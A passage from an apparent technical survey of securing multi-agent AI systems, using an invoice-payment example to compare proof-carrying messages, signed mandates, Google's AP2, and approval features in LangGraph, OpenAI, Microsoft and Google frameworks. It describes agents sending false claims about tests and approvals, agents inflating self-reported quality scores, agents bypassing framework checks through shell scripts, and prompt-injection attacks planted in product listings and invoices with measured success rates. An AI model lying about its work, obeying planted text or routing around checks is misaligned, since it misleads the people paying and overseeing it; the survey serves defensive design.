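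The command "pytest || true" returns a success code whether or not the tests pass, so the protocol accepts a claim about test results only if it refers to a single, plain test command.

#### Results on false claims

Ghosh generated 926 messages from real tool runs and approvals. Of these, 712 were lies, such as invented events, edited records and approvals of something else. For comparison, he modelled what a receiver could check under existing protocols:

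| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain Agent2Agent) | 712 |
| Signature on the sender's Agent Card | 712 |
| Sender's signature on each request, with replay checks | 682 |
| Sender's signature, log receipts and signed payment mandates together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

Checking the sender's signature caught nothing except some replayed messages, because a lying sender can validly sign a lie. With Proof-Carrying Messages, the receiver rejected 626 of the lies and marked another 76 as unproven. None of the 72 claims that rested on an agent's own report counted as proven.

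The protocol missed two of the four targets that Ghosh set in advance. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, but it proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%. For each of the two unproven claims, a web server had returned "not found". The executor recorded this as a failed call, so the receiver rejected a true claim that the agent had reached the server.

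Ghosh designed the protocol, wrote its main implementation and chose the lies, so an independent test would be valuable. He also fixed flaws between runs, after a first version accepted 23 of 687 lies. The figures for other protocols come from models he built from their specifications, not from the products.

A message with one claim and its proof is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same message without the proof. Checking it takes about a millisecond, though the sender may first wait about a second for the signer to publish a hash that covers the new records. The evidence needn't use any tokens, because no model has to read it.

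#### What the records leave open

All ten accepted lies used genuine but outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the tests had failed after a later code change. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that had since been overwritten. A record shows that an event happened, but because the sender chooses which records to attach, the receiver cannot tell whether a later event undid it.

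Receivers can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence and, for a file, by comparing its current hash with the one in the record. Ghosh also proposes that a later version include every record between the event and the message, which would add about one kilobyte per record. The signed authorisation receipts in *CATP* (2026) have a similar gap. A receipt preserves the decision as the framework enforced it, even if the policy later changes, but it doesn't cover later log entries or undisclosed logs.

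Receivers also have to trust the signer. Anyone who steals its key can forge messages, approvals and log records, so the signer should run on a different machine from the agents, or at least under a different user account.

Even with an honest signer and fresh records, a proven approval can be for the wrong account if the employee did not notice the number. The protocol's four claim types (passing tests, approvals, contact with a web host and written files) also do not cover whether a document supports a statement. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes receipts that link each claim in an agent's answer to an exact version and passage of a document. It tests separately whether the receipt is intact and whether the passage supports the claim. The invoice would pass both tests because the grey line gives 7745 as the account.

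### Agents that rate themselves

An orchestrator's choice of subagent can depend on claims about quality. If several outside companies offer invoice readers, the orchestrator may have little information about them beyond each company's own claims. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, using a cheaper subagent made the system much easier to fool.

*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the LLM Delegate Protocol, in which each agent publishes a card with more than 20 details, including its model and a quality score from 0 to 1. Each result can also carry a confidence score, which the agent may have reported itself. In a 15-task test where a model combined answers from three agents, the combined answers were worse with noisy confidence scores than with no scores.

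An extension of the protocol labels each quality score with its source. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) describes four possible sources: the agent's own report, the framework's measurements of past calls, a named third party's attestation, and an outside benchmark. An orchestrator can then ignore scores that agents gave themselves.

Prakash simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their scores. Always choosing the agent with the highest self-reported score gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by attested score. The last figure assumes perfect attestation, since the simulation used each agent's true quality as its attested score. Choosing by self-reported score did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of the 36 other set-ups tested, mainly those with many dishonest agents and large exaggerations.

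A small test with Claude models gives weaker support. On ten tasks, choosing agents by self-reported quality scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing by attested quality and choosing at random both scored 9.30. Attestation therefore avoided the exaggerating agent but did no better than chance. Choosing by attested quality always selected Claude Sonnet, which also judged the answers and may have favoured its own.

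Prakash did not build a service to attest to the scores. The protocol still lacks rules for who may issue an attestation, how the issuer signs it and when it expires, and a score can go out of date when a company updates its model. The protocol's token limits also depend on self-reports. An orchestrator can set a limit of 6,000 tokens for a task and reject a result that took 8,200, but a dishonest agent can report that it used 5,000.

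## Signed grants of authority

The employee's request for payment passes through the orchestrator and a message between agents before the payments agent calls the bank. The bank cannot tell from the resulting payment request what the employee agreed to. A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do, for whom and within what limits. The agents pass it along with the task, so the bank can check it without trusting them.

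### From the employee to the payments agent

Suppose the employee approves payments of up to $5,000 to one supplier, and the framework turns that approval into a mandate for the orchestrator. The payments agent has only one invoice to pay, so the orchestrator issues it a second mandate with less authority:

| Field | Employee's mandate | Orchestrator's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Granted by | The employee | The orchestrator |
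| Granted to | The orchestrator's public key | The payments agent's public key |
| Action | Pay invoices from supplier 114 | Pay invoice 318 from supplier 114 |
| Account | Not specified | The one ending 2210 |
| Limit | $5,000 in total | $4,200, in one payment |
| Expires | 17:00 today | 09:30 today |
| Parent | None | Hash of the employee's mandate |

The employee's key signs the first mandate and the orchestrator's key signs the second. The payments agent signs its payment request and attaches both. The bank, or a payment service in front of it, then checks that:

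1. the employee's signature is valid, under a key the bank already trusts;
2. the key named in the employee's mandate signed the orchestrator's mandate;
3. nothing in the orchestrator's mandate is broader than the employee's;
4. the key named in the orchestrator's mandate signed the payment request, and the request fits every limit;
5. neither mandate has expired, and nobody has withdrawn either of them;
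6. the payment does not take total spending under the employee's mandate past $5,000.

The third check lets an agent narrow the authority it received but never widen it. If the orchestrator signed a mandate for $6,000, the bank would reject it because the amount exceeds the orchestrator's own authority. The fourth check makes a stolen mandate useless to anyone without the payments agent's private key.

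The running total is easy to overlook. If the bank checked each mandate separately, the orchestrator could issue two for $4,200, each within the $5,000 limit, and the company would lose $8,400. Two banks that accept the same mandate need a shared record of what the agents have spent.

A chain of mandates also restricts only what the employee's mandate covers. If the orchestrator follows the grey line on the invoice when it writes the second mandate, it will enter the account ending 7745. The third check will pass, because the employee's mandate specifies no account. This is the same weakness as pre-signing injection. If the framework had copied the account ending 2210 from the supplier register into the employee's mandate, the bank would refuse to pay 7745.

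### Authenticated prompts

*Protecting Context and Prompts* applies the same idea to every instruction in a workflow. The paper calls the signed, linked messages described earlier authenticated prompts. Each carries a policy that lists what the agent may use (*A*), what it may not use (*D*), and constraints such as read-only access. When an agent derives a new prompt, the framework computes the new policy from those of the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation:

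*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

The child may use only what all three policies allow and none forbids. Where their constraints differ, the strictest applies. If the employee's request forbids access to payroll, no instruction derived from it can grant that access, however many agents it passes through.

The paper proves that permissions never grow along such a chain and that a denial at one level holds at every later level. The proofs are short because an intersection can only remove permissions. A limit on the chain's length guards against an instruction drifting from the original through many small changes.

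The paper also claims that even an adversarial agent with its own signing key cannot escape these limits, but that depends on who calculates the policy. The published verification procedure checks the caller's signature, then intersects the policy attached to the call with those of the tool and the organisation. It does not compare the attached policy with the parent's. An agent that skipped the derivation code and signed a wider policy itself might therefore be able to take actions the parent's policy forbids, unless the tool's or organisation's policy also forbids them. A receiving service should compare the attached policy with the parent's.

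The paper reports 100% detection across six categories of attack, no false positives and 1.8% overhead. It calls the categories exhaustive, but doesn't give the number of trials and defers the full evaluation to a later version. The main limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that someone has to write the right policy. For example, a payment to 7745 within the $5,000 limit would not violate the policy.

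### OAuth tokens for subagents

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. When a user approves an app's request to read their calendar, for example, a central authorization server issues the app a token, and the calendar service accepts the token in place of the user's password.

*SD Agent*, a draft specification from Cisco (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), describes how one agent can use OAuth token exchange to delegate work to another. For example, an orchestrator delegating to a payments agent would send its token to the authorization server, name the payments agent and ask for a narrower scope. The server would check the orchestrator's token, apply any restrictions and return a new token that only the payments agent should use. The draft requires that a subagent never receive broader permissions than the agent that delegated to it, and recommends an identifier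 that lets an auditor trace the work across agents.

A scope is normally a short label such as "payments", which cannot express a $4,200 limit. Rich authorization requests, a separate OAuth extension, replace the label with structured fields such as the payee, account and amount. In the example, the two extensions together could give the payments agent a token with the same limits as the orchestrator's mandate.

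With token exchange, the bank needs to trust only the authorization server and doesn't have to check a chain of signatures. The server can also keep the running total and withdraw access in one place. But every handoff needs a call to the server, so delegation stops when the server is down. If the agents belong to different companies, each company's services must also trust the other's server.

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who holds it, so Nandakumar and Jennings require protection against stolen credentials, such as proof that the caller holds a particular private key. In their scheme, a service rejects proofs more than five minutes old. Their draft is informational, and the February 2026 version expired on 1 September.

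### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let agents shop and pay on people's behalf. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, any role that communicates through a language model is a potential attacker. Ordinary code must therefore perform all the checks, and the screen where the user gives consent, called the trusted surface, must not use a language model.

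Each purchase has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised the purchase. The Payment Mandate shows the credential provider (such as a digital wallet) and the payment processor that the user authorised payment for it. Both contain a hash of the same merchant-signed checkout. If someone attaches the Payment Mandate to a different checkout, the hashes will not match.

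#### When the user is present

1. The shopping agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The user reads and approves them there, and the trusted surface obtains the signatures.
4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate and asks its processor to take the payment.
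6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which serve with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary web checkout can often replace this process, since the user is there to approve the final basket anyway.

#### When the user is absent

Suppose the employee wants the assistant to buy printer toner when the price falls below $200. No basket exists yet, so the employee approves open mandates, which contain the agent's public key and constraints such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. AP2 recommends that these mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

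When the price falls, the agent signs closed mandates for the actual purchase with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider check that the purchase meets the constraints they receive. The agent reveals to each party only the constraints that party needs, so the merchant does not have to learn everything the employee authorised.

To prevent duplicate purchases, AP2 forbids the shopping agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. Because the protocol also treats the agent as a potential attacker, the receiving services cannot rely on the agent to follow this rule and need their own record of which mandates it has used.

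AP2 also does not cover the chain in the purchasing example, because version 0.2 leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope. A company could give the payments agent its own AP2 mandate, but it would need another mechanism to enforce the orchestrator's narrower limits.

#### Status in late 2026

Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google transferred the protocol that spring to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. It was not yet a finished standard in late August, when, according to AP2, two FIDO working groups were to continue its standardisation. In *Beyond the Mandate*, published the same month, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own.

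### Valid mandates for the wrong purchase

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early study of AP2, pointed out that the protocol checks signatures but does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. Two later analyses examine the consequences in detail.

#### A $50 limit that became $80

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 and then leaves:

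1. A software update has weakened the instructions of the subagent that compares mandates with the user's request. It now accepts a higher limit if the context seems to justify one.
2. The merchant's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quote gives a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent copies this into the open Payment Mandate, which now has an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who gets paid.
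4. The approval screen describes the camera as costing about $50 and presents the rest as headroom. The user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80, and every signature and constraint is valid.

The screen showed the change in full but presented it as routine. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, not a subagent's prompt, determine when to query a mandate. The screen should display the exact maximum, state plainly when there is no payee restriction, and reject any maximum above the user's limit. The purchasing assistant may therefore take the amount to pay from the invoice, but must never treat anything in the invoice as a reason to raise the $5,000 limit.

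Other threats involve reusing an authorisation. Aviv and colleagues rated replay slightly more severe for multi-agent systems, at 6.7 out of 10 compared with 6.3, because several agents could use one authorisation at the same time. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not measure how often an attack succeeds.

#### One sentence in a product listing

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, did measure success rates. They ran the sample AP2 software for purchases with the user present and planted text in merchants' product descriptions:

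| Attack | What the planted text does | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to alter the basket, for example by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | Claims that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

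Selection Whisper is the hardest to stop because it contains no instruction. The agent believes a false statement about stock and recommends the more expensive product. If the user approves, the mandates accurately record a real product at its listed price. The approval screen can also be accurate but omit the cheaper product the user would have preferred.

The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and on GPT-5.5 in 41.1% of cases. It worked on Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2% of cases, and that model often resisted by proposing to check the claim with the merchant. Models can therefore resist the attack, but AP2 cannot require every company to use one that does.

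The rates in the table come from small models and from attacks whose wording the researchers had refined. Vault Whisper, for example, succeeded 32% of the time in its first round of wording and 90% in its third. For Selection Whisper, a success means the agent recommended the wrong product, not that a person bought it.

The sample agent also left the mandates' constraints empty, and AP2's software finds no violation in an empty list. Louck and colleagues estimated what filled-in constraints would have achieved by applying them to recorded outcomes from 27 models, using a version of the attacks that relied on false facts:

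- A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 payments to the wrong recipient.
- A ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated charges.
- The same ceiling accepted all 597 unrequested add-ons, because they did not change the total.

A mandate that permits payments only to the account ending 2210 would stop the $4,200 payment to the account ending 7745, regardless of what the agents believed after reading the invoice.

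### Checking the purchase against the request

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds a different check for each attack.

For credential lookups, the agent can no longer choose whose payment methods to request. It supplies only a session number, and the wallet identifies the logged-in customer. The wallet returns a single-use token tied to the session, the basket and the merchant, so another merchant cannot use it.

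To detect altered baskets, A-VIP saves a copy of each listing when the agent first displays it. Before payment, ordinary code compares the basket with that copy. The code rejects items the agent never displayed, changed prices, excessive quantities, totals that do not add up and payments to a different merchant. Tax and delivery can appear as separate lines if the listing showed them or the user authorised them.

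In the tests, these two checks blocked the attacks they were designed for and rejected no legitimate purchases. They accepted all 68 baskets that Selection Whisper produced, as expected, because nothing in those baskets contradicted the listings.

A-VIP handles that attack by asking the user to confirm the extra spending if they set no budget and the agent chose a more expensive product than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 baskets. On 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it also asked for confirmation on all 16 that had no budget and none of the eight that had one.

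Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget to avoid the unnecessary prompts and say that this does not reduce coverage, but I am not convinced. As they describe the rule, any budget turns off the prompt, so a merchant could still steer a user with a $200 budget from a $120 product to a $190 one. The rule would also miss a promoted product that costs no more than the alternative. Code flagged the 68 baskets, and the study did not test whether people would reject them. In the simulated day of errands described earlier, people approved 46% of the unrequested actions that a model had flagged for them.

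### Approvals signed by a person

A signature on the employee's mandate shows only that someone used the employee's key. If the key is stored on a computer where agents run commands, an agent may have used it. Several companies now sell or propose ways to tie an approval to a person. Most of what follows comes from their own descriptions of their products.

A passkey is a private key held on a phone, computer or security key. It normally signs only after the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. If the data to sign includes a hash of the payment, the signature covers that exact payment. But an ordinary passkey prompt shows the site's name, not the amount, so the employee still has to trust the approval screen to show the payment correctly.

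IBM describes a system built with the identity company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico. Agents propose actions, and a policy engine lets routine ones proceed. For a risky action, Auth0 sends the responsible person a request, such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", through a channel that the agent's conversation does not control. For the highest-risk actions, that person must also tap a physical security key. IBM claims this proves a specific, verified person authorised the action. The tap shows that someone had the key, but not that they read the request.

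Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* covers two other products. One of them, Hypr's AgentPass, sends agents' tool calls through a gateway and asks a supervisor to approve sensitive ones with a passkey. Administrators can apply the same rules to subagents that coding tools start, but the gateway can currently route and block their traffic only on macOS.

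With Proof's x401, a website asks for evidence of the user's identity and approval before it accepts an agent's action. The user reviews the action and authorises it biometrically, and a hardware-protected key signs the approved terms. According to Proof, the website can then verify the evidence itself. This would suit payments between companies, but only where the receiving website has adopted x401.

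HAPS, from the biometrics company iProov, is a proposed format for recording that a person approved a specific action. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes the specification as experimental, with partial sample code. HAPS lets implementers choose how to prove that a person was present. iProov's version uses a liveness check, which tries to distinguish a live face from a photograph or recording.

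All of these could stop an agent from approving its own payment, but not an employee from approving the wrong account.

### Who has to build what

A mandate protects a payment only if everyone who handles it does their part:

| Party | What it must implement |
|---|---|
| Issuer (the company, wallet or authorization server that turns consent into a mandate) | An approval screen without a language model; exact values for every limit; a protected signing key; a way to withdraw a mandate |
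| Framework running the agents | A separate key for each agent, out of the model's reach; code that derives narrower mandates; delivery of the whole chain with each request |
| Receiving service | A list of trusted keys; checks on every signature and limit; a record of used mandates and total spending; refusal when a required limit is missing |

The receiving service has the most to build, and a company cannot do that work for its bank or suppliers. Until they accept mandates, the company can run its own payment gateway in front of the bank and check the mandates there. The gateway must be the only component with the bank credentials, or an agent could bypass it.

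Checking signatures takes very little time. The purchasing example needs three checks, one for each mandate and one for the payment request, which would take about 0.27 milliseconds at the speed Rajagopalan and Rao measured. Louck and colleagues cite about 3.8 milliseconds for a separate system that uses one-time numbers to prevent the reuse of AP2 mandates. They designed A-VIP to add no more than a few hundred milliseconds, without calling a language model for each request. The AP2 specification and Nandakumar and Jennings's draft give no timings.

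The time users spend on approvals is harder to estimate. AP2 requires users to approve every purchase if they are present, or to give approval in advance if they will be absent, which means thinking through the limits before seeing any product or price. IBM's account and the reports on Hypr, Proof and iProov do not cover how long an approval takes or how often people refuse one.

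## Fitting the controls into a framework, and their combined delay

A company that combines signing, provenance labels and confirmation has to run them in that order, because each depends on the one before. The framework cannot rely on a label that arrives with a message until it has verified the message's signature, and it cannot show the employee where an account number came from if the label was lost along the way.

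### One message and one payment

Suppose the invoice reader took the account ending 7745 from the grey line on the invoice. The orchestrator now sends the payments agent the instruction "Pay the supplier the given amount", with the account and amount attached as separate values. The framework handles it like this:

1. It verifies the signature, recipient, task, time and message number before any model reads the text.
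2. It adds a label to the message saying that the orchestrator sent it. The account and amount keep their existing labels, which say that both came from the invoice.
3. The payments agent's planning model reads the instruction and puts the two values into a tool call by name. The interpreter carries their labels into the call.
4. Code holds the call and checks it against the company's policy and the employee's mandate. The account is untrusted, so the code looks up the supplier in the register and finds the account ending 2210.
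5. The numbers differ, so the framework asks the employee, showing both numbers and the source of each. If they had matched, and the amount had matched the purchase order, the payment would have gone ahead without a prompt.
6. If the employee approves, the framework checks that the call still matches the approved hash, marks the approval as used and calls the bank once.
7. It records the message, the labels, the result of the policy check, the employee's answer and the bank's reply.

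The fast, exact checks run first, and user confirmation comes last. Rajagopalan and Rao use a similar order. Their code verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has swapped the policy attached to the call, and then applies the policy. A company can add slower checks after that, such as a language model that looks for unsafe prompts. These extra checks can refuse a call but cannot allow one that the code has already refused, even if an attacker fools the model.

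Rajagopalan and Rao's system writes its log in the background to save time, so a crash before the log is written could leave a payment without a record. For payments, the framework should save the approved call before it contacts the bank.

### Why a verified sender does not make the content trusted

The signature in step 1 proves that the order came from the orchestrator, but it doesn't prove that everything in the order can be trusted. If the whole order were marked as trusted, 7745 would reach the payments agent as a trusted number, which is boundary laundering.

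Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, point out that an agent may also lose track of the verified sender once the text enters its memory. They propose recording the verified sender in a provenance label that stays with the content, and having the agent check that label before a protected operation. Their simulation of vehicles sharing what they can see at a road junction did not test this part of the design.

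The join rule from single-agent tracking gives a safe way to combine the labels:

label(received value) = label(value when sent) ⊔ label(sender)

Under this rule, an untrusted sender makes a value untrusted, but a trusted sender cannot make an untrusted value trusted. For the purchasing assistant, the results would be:

| Content | Verified sender | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay the supplier the given amount", written from the employee's request alone | Orchestrator | Trusted |
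| Account 7745, copied from the invoice | Orchestrator | Untrusted |
| Account 2210, from the supplier register | Register service | Trusted |
| A bank account supplied by another company's agent | That agent | Untrusted |
| Text with no recorded origin | Any | Untrusted |

The register's number is trusted because company policy makes the register the authority on suppliers' accounts. The signature proves only that the number came from the register.

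Knowing the sender is still useful because the policy can accept payment orders from the orchestrator and refuse them from the invoice reader. The signature also stops a relay from changing the other labels. Hu and colleagues also suggest using trust requirements to choose sources. If a payment needs a trusted account number, the framework can request one from the register and ignore any number the invoice reader supplies. For suppliers already in the register, this may be the simplest defence against the grey line.

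### What common frameworks supply

Microsoft describes agent security as a responsibility shared between its framework and the developers who use it. Developers have to validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools for their own situation. The approval and security guides for four widely used frameworks describe these built-in features:

| Framework | Pausing for approval | Checks before a tool runs | Provenance labels | Message signing |
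|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, with saved state | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, including for nested agents | Yes, on individual tools | Not described | Not described |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, experimental and only in Python | Not described |
| Google Agent Development Kit | Yes, experimental | Yes, to decide whether to ask | Not described | Not described |

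Pausing is the best supported of the controls, but each framework leaves some of the work from the earlier sections to the developer.

#### LangGraph

LangChain's LangGraph represents a job as a graph of steps called nodes. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, a node can pause anywhere in its code. LangGraph saves the state and waits indefinitely for an answer, so a developer who wants approvals to expire has to add a time limit.

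When the answer arrives, LangGraph starts the node again from its first line. This matters if the node has already done something:

```
def payment_node(state):
    email_supplier("Your payment is on its way")
    approved = interrupt("Pay $4,200 to the account ending 2210?")
    if approved:
        pay(state)
```

The supplier would get the email before anyone approved the payment, and a second email once the employee answered. Write actions should therefore come after the pause or in a separate node.

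LangChain also provides middleware that intercepts tool calls after the model proposes them and before the tools run. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes a policy that specifies which calls need human review. The reviewer can approve, edit or reject a call, or answer the agent directly. The middleware combines calls that need approval at the same time into one request.

Editing lets an employee correct 7745 to 2210 without starting again. The edited call differs from the one the agent proposed, so the framework should rerun its policy checks and compute a new hash. The developer also has to validate the employee's answer. LangGraph can check it against a typed definition. If the developer supplies a plain JSON Schema instead, LangGraph passes the schema to the approval screen but doesn't enforce it.

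#### OpenAI Agents SDK

OpenAI's software kit handles approvals from subagents well. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, an approval request from a nested agent appears on the outermost run, where the application can show it to the user. The developer can require approval before the orchestrator calls the payments agent, before the payments agent calls the bank, or both. The application can save the paused run, shut down, and resume the run later.

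The "always approve" option needs care because it covers every call to the same tool for the rest of the run. If the employee chose it for a payment to 2210, a later payment to 7745 would go through without a prompt. The SDK stores the choice in the saved run, so it still applies after a restart. A developer who wants to limit the option to one account and a maximum amount has to write that check separately.

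The kit also has automatic checks called guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. In the purchasing assistant, the input guardrail would examine "please pay this" and the output guardrail would examine the report that the payment had gone through. Neither would examine the order the orchestrator sends to the payments agent. OpenAI therefore recommends putting checks next to the tool that causes the side effect.

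Applications built with the kit do not inherit Codex's Auto-review, so developers who want an automated reviewer have to add one. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends independent limits on files, networks and identities, and refusing the action if the reviewer doesn't answer in time, advice that also suits payments.

#### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft's framework is the only one of the four whose guides describe provenance labels, which its FIDES feature provides. A developer can block a tool from running when the conversation contains untrusted data, or limit how confidential the data it handles may be. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious bug report and then a file of secrets. The framework blocks the agent from posting a public comment because the conversation now contains private data.

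This policy check uses the label of the whole conversation, so over-labelling occurs if the payments agent reads the invoice text directly. FIDES hides untrusted tool results by default, which should avoid some needless refusals. The developer still needs a separate check on the account argument if the system is to approve a payment because its account matches the register.

If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES marks its output as untrusted and public by default. Microsoft describes this default as secure because it marks the output as untrusted. But because the output is also marked public, FIDES would treat salaries from an unlabeled payroll tool as safe to send outside the company. Every tool that returns confidential data therefore needs an explicit label.

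One setting turns policy violations into approval requests instead of refusals. It applies to the whole configuration, which seems too broad for a company that wants a person to decide about new bank accounts but wants any attempt to send out a password refused. Microsoft also offers a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. A company could use this mode to count how many ordinary invoices would trigger a refusal before turning on enforcement.

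#### Google Agent Development Kit

Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* explains how a developer can require approval for every use of a tool or write a function that decides based on the arguments. In Google's example, reimbursements above 1,000 need confirmation. The function checks one amount at a time, so the developer still has to add a running total.

The person can also return a value instead of a yes or no. Google's sample tool for requesting leave uses the smaller of the days requested and the days approved, so the person can reduce the request but not increase it. A payment tool could treat the amount the same way.

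Approvals can arrive through a web interface, so a company can send requests by email or chat. Each answer must include the request's identifier. Google's sample answer includes a user name but no proof of who sent it, so a company should authenticate the approver before forwarding the answer. The feature does not work with the kit's database session service or the one for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Developers who need an approval to wait overnight should test whether their chosen storage survives a restart.

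#### MCP and the connections between frameworks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The framework that calls an MCP tool can pause for approval before the call. OpenAI's kit, for example, can require approval for MCP tools that OpenAI calls on the developer's behalf, and either a person or code can approve or reject the call.

*Secure multi-agent orchestration*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns that organisations must add their own security controls on top of MCP and Agent2Agent. It recommends signing and encrypting messages that cross a trust boundary or pass through an intermediary, with separate signing keys for each trust zone. Message signing appears at the third of the guide's five maturity levels for companies. AWS sells the services it recommends, but queued messages need signatures whichever supplier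 a company uses.

### One security layer for nine frameworks

Rajagopalan and Rao tried to avoid separate security code for each product. They connected their system to MCP, Agent2Agent, the OpenAI and Claude interfaces, LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex and Haystack. For each one, a short adapter translates the product's own operations into four steps:

1. Register each agent and tool and give it a key.
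2. Sign each call.
3. Verify the call and apply the policy before it runs.
4. Sign the result as evidence that the operation finished.

Each product needs a different adapter. An MCP server becomes a registered agent, and each of its tools gets a separate key. For the OpenAI and Claude interfaces, a company can put checks around both the model service and the application's tools, or around the tools alone. Checking only the tools is simpler and still lets code check a payment before the payment is made. LangChain also needs protection for its memory and for the way it joins tools, because checks on individual tools would leave both exposed.

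The signed results in step 4 let a policy require work to happen in a certain order. For the purchasing assistant, the policy could allow a payment only if the matching tool had signed a statement that the invoice agreed with the purchase order. The payments agent could not satisfy the rule by claiming that someone had made the comparison.

The adapters show that one design can fit many products, but their length is a poor measure of the total effort. A company still has to write the policies and label its data sources. Rajagopalan and Rao leave integration costs and tests on production workloads to a companion paper. Under their rule for combining policies, a missing policy adds no restrictions. If a developer added a payment tool without a policy, only the caller's policy would restrict it. Refusing any write action that lacks a policy would be safer.

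### Actions and messages outside the framework

All of these controls, including Rajagopalan and Rao's, rely on agents acting and communicating through the framework. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to bypass the framework without unusual skill. If the payments agent can read the bank password and reach the bank over the network, it can write a short script that makes the payment directly. The framework would handle this as a shell command, and no code would check the account number.

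Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* points out that anything an agent can do for a user, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. To find such gaps, a developer should therefore list both the tools in the agent's instructions and what its computer account can reach, including files and network addresses.

For the purchasing assistant, the payment gateway described earlier closes this gap if network rules also block every other route to the bank. Even a compromised payments agent then cannot exceed the employee's limits. Rajagopalan and Rao similarly note that a remote service can check a call even after an attacker has bypassed the checks on the sender's machine.

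Messages need the same treatment. Two agents that share a folder or can edit the same web page can exchange text without a signature or a label. AWS recommends enforcing permitted communication paths in both the network and the application. It also notes that companies often monitor the health of each agent but miss unexpected paths between them. In the purchasing assistant, any direct traffic from the invoice reader to the payments agent should raise an alarm, because the invoice reader is supposed to send all its reports to the orchestrator.

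A company can close these routes only on systems it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the last two, failures can arise between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. The purchasing company should therefore treat anything a supplier's agents send as untrusted and run its own checks before paying.

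### A delay budget

The combined delay depends on the job, but an example shows which parts matter. Suppose the purchasing assistant handles a job with ten model calls, six signed messages, two model-based checks and two confirmations. Assume the steps run one at a time, each model call takes 2 seconds and a person takes 15 seconds to answer each confirmation prompt. The signing and checking times come from Rajagopalan and Rao's measurements.

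| Part of the job | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 10 × 2 s | 20 s |
| Signing and verifying messages | 6 × about 0.19 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Model-based checks | 2 × 150–500 ms | 0.3–1.0 s |
| Confirmations | 2 × 15 s | 30 s |
| Total | | 50.3–51.0 s |

If *h* is the number of confirmations, the total in seconds is between 20.3 + 15*h* and 21.0 + 15*h*:

| Confirmations | Total time | Share spent waiting for a person |
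|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3–21.0 s | 0% |
| 1 | 35.3–36.0 s | about 42% |
| 2 | 50.3–51.0 s | about 59% |
| 5 | 95.3–96.0 s | about 78% |
| 10 | 170.3–171.0 s | about 88% |

The agents' model calls take the most time unless there are two or more confirmations, in which case waiting for people takes the most. Signing adds far less delay unless it runs on a slow security chip. Without such a chip, the system would have to sign and verify more than 10,000 messages to add as much delay as one model call. Sambrook and Sovio measured 1.3 seconds per signature on their chip, including session checks, and at that rate six signatures would take almost eight seconds.

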